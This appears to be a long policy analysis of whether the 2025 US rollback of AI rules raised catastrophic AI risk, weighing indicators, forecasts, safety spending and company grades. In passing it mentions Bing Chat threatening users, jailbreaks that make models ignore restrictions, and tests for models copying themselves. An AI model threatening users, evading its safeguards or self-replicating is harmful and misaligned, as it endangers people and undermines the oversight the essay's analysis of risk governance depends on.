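# Indicators that could show whether the AI deregulation of 2025 raised catastrophic risk

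## What was deregulated in 2025, and what came back in 2026?

In the United States, the Biden administration had created rules and institutions meant to keep the most capable AI systems safe. Starting on its first day in office in 2025, the Trump administration withdrew or weakened many of them and put growth and competition with China first. Several allied governments moved the same way, though less far. Together these decisions make up the 2025 turn. Critics warned that it would raise catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large harm from AI, such as a mass-casualty attack, a crippling cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems.

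Nobody can measure catastrophic risk from AI directly, but people can watch indicators that should change when the risk does, such as how much work companies put into safety or how often AI systems cause serious incidents. Connecting any indicator to the 2025 deregulation requires knowing which rules it removed, and some of the best-known ones had never been in force.

### Frontier models and the promises about them

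The worry about catastrophe centres on the few companies that build frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes these as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. The term "frontier developers" usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models.

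Much of the restraint on these companies is self-imposed. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire and promises certain protections if they do. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a promise takes effect. A typical threshold might be that a model can give a person with ordinary scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. The protections, called safeguards, include filters that block answers about dangerous pathogens and tight security around a model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the developer's permission. Before 2025, no federal law required a company to have a framework, and a company that had one could rewrite it.

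### The measures of 2025

The federal rule that most directly affected frontier developers was Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's role in national defence, to make companies report to the government, but it gave the government no power to hold a model back. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to disclose their training plans, their protections against the theft of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance appeared, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found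 and exploited software flaws, or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The main American measures that followed in 2025 were these:

- 20 January: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and so removed the instruction on which the reporting duty rested.
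- 23 January: In a replacement order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy, told officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under the old order that stood in its way, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.
- 13 May: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department abandoned a regulation that would have rationed exports of advanced AI chips country by country.
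- 3 June: The US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new mission that the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out.
- 23 July: The White House published its AI Action Plan, whose text AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, and in it advised agencies to look for rules to repeal and to weigh a state's AI laws when deciding on its funding.
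- 11 December: In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged "onerous".

Abroad, the shift was more one of emphasis. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how international AI summits focused on safety in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, then on investment in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The European Commission withdrew a draft directive on liability for AI, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying parts of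 the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Kraus attributes much of this to American influence, but some of it predates Trump's second term. France, Germany and Italy were already resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when France had its own AI start-up, Mistral, to protect.

### What had legal force

The revocation of 20 January was the only American measure that ended a binding duty frontier developers were already under. That duty was only partly in place. The Commerce Department had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier models, according to Inside Government Contracts (2024), a law firm's blog. But the standing rule that would have made reporting regular, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024),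 was still a draft. As a direct result of the revocation, officials could no longer rely on the order to demand red-team results or an account of how a company guarded its weights. The revocation did not allow companies to build anything the government had previously forbidden.

The replacement order also told the White House budget office to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Those memoranda were binding too, but only on the agencies, so they did not directly govern what a frontier developer does before releasing a model.

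The chip rule, by contrast, never took effect. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, and the Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that most of the world would have faced caps on chip imports, which providers could raise by meeting security standards and reporting rules, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries would have remained cut off from advanced chips. The rule also contained the first American controls on exporting the weights of powerful models. Dropping it changed nothing that companies were doing in April 2025, but it may well have changed what they did in 2026. The Commerce Department loosened policy by dropping the rule, but it also warned industry that day about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be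 used to train Chinese models.

CAISI belongs among the voluntary practices. The old institute tested models only with developers' agreement, and Lutnick's statement kept that arrangement, providing for voluntary agreements and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The centre's later work gives MacKenzie some support, since it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. But Carvao has a point about priorities. The centre was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an unusual task for a testing body,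 and the statement's examples of risk do not include self-replication, which Biden's order had named.

The Action Plan is harder to classify. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, notes that its key measures were only proposals, though Trump signed three orders the same day to carry some of them out. The orders covered data-centre permits, technology exports and perceived ideological bias in the AI that the government buys. In the plan, the White House wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from the government's AI risk guidelines, none of which has much to do with catastrophe. But it also wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does. It also proposed a new, enforceable requirement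 that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

In 2025 the federal government threatened state AI laws but did not displace them. In the spring, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that the attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew support. The December order repealed no state law, but it could immediately make legislators and governors think about lawsuits and lost grants.

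### The partial return of 2026

Federal policy partly reversed from May 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, along with renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this "a sharp change", and a Lawfare commentary that month judged that the era of limited government intervention looked to be over. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described as a fundamental shift. On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of this restored the 2023 reporting duty. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation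 and Security* (2026), invites developers to share models with the government for up to 30 days and expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that it places no formal obligation on developers. The accord is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". The period to be judged therefore runs from late January 2025 to early May 2026, about sixteen months, although decisions made in that period, such as a company's choice not to hire a safety team, could have effects long afterwards.

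### Two hypotheses

Whether deregulation raised catastrophic risk depends on how the risk compares with what it would have been without deregulation. A comparison with 2024 would mislead, because models have become far more capable since then, and the danger may have grown with them whatever Washington did.

The government's loss of information is only part of the case that deregulation raised the risk. Companies adopt safety frameworks voluntarily, and because the frameworks take money and time, a company in a race has reasons to trim them. The prospect of regulation is one reason not to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a Cambridge research institute on the risks of emerging technologies, told the news site Context in February 2025 that the administration's stance might lead American companies to stop developing frameworks. He also feared that with fewer government researchers working on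 AI safety, criminals and hostile states would find weaknesses more easily. That same month, Google deleted from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Kraus worries that governments that let cooperation on AI risk lapse may one day have to improvise in a crisis, without shared institutions or much trust in one another. The NYU Stern Center also called deregulation dangerous, but its examples were teenagers' safety on Instagram and unhealthy attachment to chatbots, which are serious harms but not catastrophic ones.

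The rival hypothesis is that deregulation left catastrophic risk unchanged or lowered it. The argument for unchanged risk is that there was little binding law to remove, government testing continued, and companies have their own reasons to be cautious. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Context that safety would become a selling point and that users would reject seriously harmful systems whatever the law required. This reasoning is more convincing for products that harm their own customers than for a model that serves its customers well but helps one of them attack someone else.

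The claim that risk fell needs more support. Its supporters can argue that CAISI, no longer occupied with disputes over bias and misinformation, was free to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where the largest harms lie. They can also cite the White House's argument in the Action Plan that adversaries will soon have the dangerous capabilities now found in American frontier models. On that view, an American lead gives the country time to prepare defences. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, was enthusiastic about the section on evaluating frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

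Much of the disagreement is about why companies had kept their voluntary promises. If they had their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, concern for their reputation or sincere alarm at what they were building, then ending one unfinished reporting requirement should have changed little. But if they kept the promises because they expected to be regulated eventually, a change of tone in Washington could have weakened safeguards that no federal rule had ever required.

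## How can a risk be tracked when the catastrophe has not happened?

AI has not caused a catastrophe in the nearly two years since January 2025, but this is very weak evidence that deregulation did not raise the risk.

If every year carries the same unknown probability p of a catastrophe, independently of other years, the chance of two years in a row without one is (1 − p)². At the 95% level, two such years are compatible with any value of p that gives them at least a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)² equal to 0.05 gives the largest such value, 1 − √0.05, or about 78% a year. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general result for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. With n patients and an accepted error rate of α, the upper limit on the risk is 1 − α^(1/n). The paper warns against inferring from such a trial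 that a treatment is harmless. Hardly anyone thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is near 78%, but the reasons for rejecting that figure have to come from evidence other than the absence of a catastrophe so far. By this method, it would take 149 years without a catastrophe to exclude an annual risk of 2%.

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that good record among the reasons engineers neglected warnings. After nine successes, the formula still allows a chance of disaster as high as 28% per launch.

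The record helps even less with the narrower question of whether deregulation raised the risk. Someone might think it equally likely that the 2025 deregulation doubled the annual risk from 1% to 2% and that it changed nothing. The probability of two years without a catastrophe was 0.98², or 96.04%, if the risk doubled, and 0.99², or 98.01%, if it did not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, this person's belief that the risk doubled falls from 50% to 96.04 / (96.04 + 98.01), or about 49.5%. After forty years without a catastrophe, it would still be 40%. Even a catastrophe would raise it only to about 67%, leaving a one-in-three chance that deregulation had made no difference, because a catastrophe would be just twice as probable if the risk had doubled.

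None of this supports the critics' case against deregulation either, because the 78% is an upper bound and the true figure could be close to zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the same point about physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The absence of natural disasters of that kind puts an upper bound on the risk but does not estimate it. For extinction, even the bound is questionable. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is poor evidence that planets are safe. This argument does not apply to an attack that kills a million people, because most people would survive to observe it.

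A lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence of safety unless someone has looked carefully for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. Monitoring for AI incidents is patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which nuclear safety researchers study when there are no meltdowns to learn from.

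### Links between policy and harm

If deregulation makes a catastrophe more likely, it does so through a chain of causes. A change of policy affects how thoroughly companies test their models, how well they guard them, and how many people they put on safety. This behaviour affects exposure, meaning how many people or poorly controlled AI systems can use a dangerous ability without effective safeguards to stop them. Exposure then affects how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but signs of changes in company behaviour and exposure can be observed all the time.

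The survival of state AI laws measures policy itself. Developers' safety effort and their use of outside testers measure conduct. The safeguard lag measures exposure, as the time between a model crossing a capability threshold and the safeguards meant for it working. Incidents are harm on a small scale. The capability gap between the United States and China influences this chain from outside, because it affects how much companies hurry and how willing governments are to slow them down.

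Indicators close to policy, such as safety staffing, respond quickly but have an uncertain connection with harm. A company could dismiss half its safety staff without affecting exposure to risk if those people had been writing reports that nobody used. Incidents are themselves harm, but they respond late and have many causes besides policy.

A good indicator needs a baseline from before 2025, because data that start in the summer of that year can't show whether the trend has changed. People on both sides also need to be able to agree in advance which direction is worse. This can be difficult, because more incident reports could mean more danger or better reporting, and a rising score on a safety test might not mean a safer model. Casper and colleagues cite research which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly track a model's general capability.

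A count of safety researchers or incidents means little unless it is divided by the total number of researchers or the amount of AI in use, both of which have grown very fast. The measure should also be difficult to game. A company can lengthen its safety reports without testing any more than before. Casper and colleagues also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so a short record may reflect legal advice rather than safety.

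### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long managed the risk of disasters before they happen. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts those industries' methods to AI. In this framework, a key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work, such as how many times a month users get past a model's safeguards.

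If a risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator paired with it must reach a corresponding level. That level of control depends on the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society has decided to accept. Any two of these three values determine the third. In an example that Campos and colleagues made up for illustration, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, needs a certain grade of protection against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control has to stop development until it can.

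The Federal Aviation Administration sets the risk tolerance for aviation at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a figure. They concluded that companies were setting one implicitly, through their choice of protections, and that outsiders could hardly tell what it was. Company policies are often vague about controls too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 6% for its control indicators, partly because the company promised "rigorous" security without defining the word. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that emerging practice in frontier AI often fits badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

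The distinction between risk and control indicators matters for judging deregulation because models were going to become more capable whatever Washington did, so a rise in the risk indicators is weak evidence about the policy. If the 2025 deregulation did damage, most of it should appear in the control indicators, as protections that are weaker or arrive later than they otherwise would have at the same level of capability. The safeguard lag is useful here because it measures the time between a risk indicator crossing its threshold and the matching control indicator reaching its own. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch external risk indicators, such as growing criminal use of language models, which a company's own tests would miss.

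### How much should an indicator change anyone's mind?

The usual tool for tracking such a risk is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a developer cuts the time it gives outside testers from a month to a week. In this example, with invented numbers, the cut had a 60% chance of happening if deregulation raised the risk and a 40% chance if it did not, because competition alone might have led to it. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5.

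The ratio updates a belief once the belief is expressed as odds, which are then multiplied by the ratio. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by a ratio of 1.5 gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%. An observation that is equally probable whether or not deregulation raised the risk has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief, however alarming it looks. A rise in the raw number of AI incidents may have a ratio close to 1, since wider use of AI would push the number up regardless of federal policy.

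If six observations with a ratio of 1.5 each were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and raise a belief from 50% to about 92%. Independence here means that someone who already knew whether deregulation had raised the risk would learn nothing about one indicator from seeing another. Indicators of AI companies' behavior do not meet this condition, because one event can change several of them at once. When a rival releases a stronger model, a developer may shorten its outside tests, move safety researchers onto the product and postpone a safeguard, all in the same month. Six indicators that share one cause count as one observation and raise the belief only to about 60%. If the six had two separate causes, the belief would reach about 69%.

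The number of worrying indicators matters less than the number of separate reasons behind them. Several indicators may also share a reason that has nothing to do with policy, which is the problem of confounders.

People who disagree about AI risk seem to expect little from any single indicator. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer. The median pair stood 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

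### Asking experts directly

A forecast is an expert's estimate of how probable the catastrophe is. It is subjective, but it measures the risk directly instead of through the chain of indicators.

The closest match to the question of safeguards is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. Its researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked each person for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, and then for the same probability on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities and that certain protections were in place. The median experts' answers were:

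| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these two measures together would cut the risk by about two-thirds. That estimate indicates which way a change in the control indicators would move the risk, and roughly how much. Deregulation did not necessarily triple the risk, because protection against jailbreaks was already voluntary before 2025.

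Such forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The same institute later found forecasters making the opposite error. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with language models to complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. People appear to have underestimated what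 AI could do on paper and overestimated how much that would help a novice in a laboratory.

The trial offers rare data on how much good evidence changes people's forecasts. After learning the result and seeing one another's predictions, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, roughly the effect of a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against an outbreak. The indicators available for the 2025 deregulation are much harder to interpret than the result of a randomised experiment like this one.

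The earlier experts estimated that the risk would be about 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI then did so, but this later panel still started at 0.3%. The two groups had different members and defined an outbreak differently, but the comparison suggests that forecasters revise their estimates less when an event happens than they predicted they would.

Estimates of catastrophe in general vary far more, mostly because the word has no fixed meaning. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise after reading one another's reasons. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if governments and organisations added no new protections. A catastrophe could mean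 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, used a much higher bar, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of that kind by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. Because the definitions differ, the gap between the two results can't be read as a change in risk.

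Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about a world with practical protections in place. The experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in that world, compared with 18 under business as usual. They evidently think protection matters, but they compared business as usual with a better-protected world, not with the policy of 2024.

### Does any forecast span the turn?

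Forecasts can show whether expert opinion shifted with the policy only if similar people answered the same question before and after January 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question framing, respondent selection and anchoring on a suggested number as known faults of expert surveys, and recommends repeated questions to a stable panel as a partial remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel, but its first round took place in the summer of 2025, months too late for a baseline (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). An earlier survey of AI researchers, in 2023, asked three differently worded questions about outcomes such as human extinction, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. However, its questions and respondents do not match those of the later panel.

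One public forecast series covers the periods before and after the 2025 deregulation. Since 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The community's estimate was 36.9% before deregulation, later 30%, and 25% by mid-2026, with 468 forecasters. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that worry about AI declined during deregulation.

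The decline does not show that the risk from AI fell, because the forecasts are of AI's share of the total risk. If the risk from AI doubled from 1% to 2% while the risk from everything else tripled from 2% to 6%, AI's share would fall from a third to a quarter. The series is also noisy. The earlier drop, from 36.9% to 30%, came while the number of forecasters rose only from 380 to 384, and it was larger than the whole decline since. The forecasts therefore give no usable before-and-after comparison, and the case has to be based on the indicators.

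### The burden of proof

Nobody can show directly whether the risk rose, so a lot depends on who has to prove their case. Casper and colleagues collected statements from people who want evidence before regulation. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. But Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy would be hard to reverse, and they supported testing and incident reporting in the meantime.

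The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. This objection is strong. If nobody can defend the figure of 1% a year, then nobody can defend the claim that deregulation raised it to 2%, or the claim that it didn't.

Casper and colleagues reply that the demand for evidence conflates two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules are how a government gets the evidence. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent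 decades asking for more research to delay regulation. This history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that Lofgren or Casado did.

By this distinction, the reporting duty that Trump revoked was a process rule, and much of the information it covered, such as red-team results, was a control indicator or could be used to build one. The revocation therefore stopped the government from collecting some of the information needed to judge whether it did harm.

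However, the loss was smaller than it sounds. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI risk and checked which ones each country had in February 2025. The United States had fully implemented one, the institute that became CAISI, and had proposed two more. The revoked order also didn't require companies to tell the public anything, so outsiders might have learned little even if it had stayed in force. Casper and colleagues may also be too quick to call the cost of needless registration "practically negligible", since they offer no measurement of it.

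Their central point holds despite these objections, because companies rarely volunteer evidence against themselves. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute made a similar observation about children and social media on a panel in June 2026. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we needed whistleblower reports and internal studies before there was enough evidence" to act.

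## Are developers putting a smaller share of their effort into safety?

If deregulation made developers less careful, the share of staff, money and computing power they devote to safety should have fallen below its pre-2025 trend. The public evidence is too limited to show whether it did. The clearest figure is one company's estimate for a single week, and most of the other evidence comes from team closures, resignations and grades from outsiders.

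### Share and amount

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power, or compute, and uses 100 of them for safety. Two years later it has 10,000 units and uses 500 for safety. The compute it uses for safety has grown fivefold, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A critic could therefore accurately report a decline while the company accurately reports an increase.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning work to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as humans intend. Because this was a fixed amount, OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full while safety's share of its total compute fell sharply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses the pledge and models a developer whose compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023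 amount would be 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

The amount spent on safety matters most for tasks of a fairly fixed size. A company with ten times as many chips does not need ten times as many researchers to build a filter for questions about pathogens. But the share is the better test of deregulation, because a company growing this fast would spend more on safety under almost any policy. A falling share would show that safety spending was not keeping up with other spending, but not why. It could fall simply because the cost of training bigger models rose faster than the cost of studying them.

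### The few figures that companies publish

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research driven by AI itself used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It released the estimate on 17 September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

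The 6% is a share of research compute, not total compute. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research and development takes between half and three-quarters of a developer's compute, 6% of that is between 3% and 4.5% of the total. A count of research compute alone could also miss filters that check customers' conversations, because those run as part of the product.

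Anthropic itself cautioned that the share of compute going to safety does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. This caveat is fair, and it makes the share hard to compare with other targets. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but that target is a share of budgets rather than compute.

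A single week cannot show a trend either. Developers train large models in bursts, so a big training run that July would have lowered safety's share even if safety researchers did as much work as before. The week also fell more than two months after federal policy began to reverse in May 2026, so the figure covers neither the sixteen months of deregulation nor the years before it.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, as companies must disclose much more about themselves before selling shares to the public. Gan quotes the company as calling its compute "a single, fungible pool" and naming four uses for it, which are research, building models, serving paying customers and the company's own needs, but not safety. The ten main points that Mowshowitz (2026) drew from the document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cover matters such as cash, compute commitments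 and who controls the company, but include no figure for safety staff or spending. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to "pay real costs for safety", though that may reflect how a company talks to investors more than a change in what it does.

Staff numbers are just as hard to find. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"), and it described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed team names. xAI did not answer, and the institute saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

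OpenAI did mention some funding in its answers. Its non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. The foundation's money is separate from the company's research budget, and OpenAI did not say how much would go to safety research.

### Closed teams and departures

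The best-known closures of safety teams came before deregulation, while Biden's executive order was in force. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, for which it had made the 20% pledge less than a year earlier. That October it disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, also left the company over safety concerns that year.

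More departures and a team closure followed under Trump. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that worked more on explaining and promoting the company's mission than on technical research. In the same month Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". The departure of another Anthropic employee, Coxon, became public in September. The State of AI, a newsletter, calls the safety resignation "a recognized genre" and notes that Coxon's came just before Anthropic was due to publish its share prospectus.

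This record does little to support either hypothesis. Well-known safety researchers left, and safety teams closed, under both administrations, so such events have a likelihood ratio near 1. They are also a poor guide to effort, because a company can close a team and move its members to similar work elsewhere, or replace a researcher within a month. The press reports resignations but usually doesn't report hiring, even when a company adds twenty safety researchers.

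Rapid hiring can shrink the share of staff who work on safety even when their number grows. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic's safety staff would have had to more than triple that year to keep their share. If they only doubled, their share fell by over 40% without anyone leaving or any change of policy in Washington.

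Mills offers a different explanation for any loss in safety's priority since then. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and they needed to keep producing better models to justify the price. That pressure would exist under strict regulation too, although the rules might limit how companies could respond to it.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts examined evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The evidence came from public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weighting of the indicators, and the institute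 averaged the grades.

The 2024 grades below come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The table omits the second edition of the grades, from summer 2025.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
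| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

At least four of the five American companies received higher grades in the winter of 2025, after almost a year of deregulation, than in 2024. This is the opposite of what the critics' hypothesis predicts. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the winter results on a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025), but the grades had been lower when the federal reporting duty still existed. Since that winter, however, grades have fallen at OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, stayed the same at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, and risen only at Meta.

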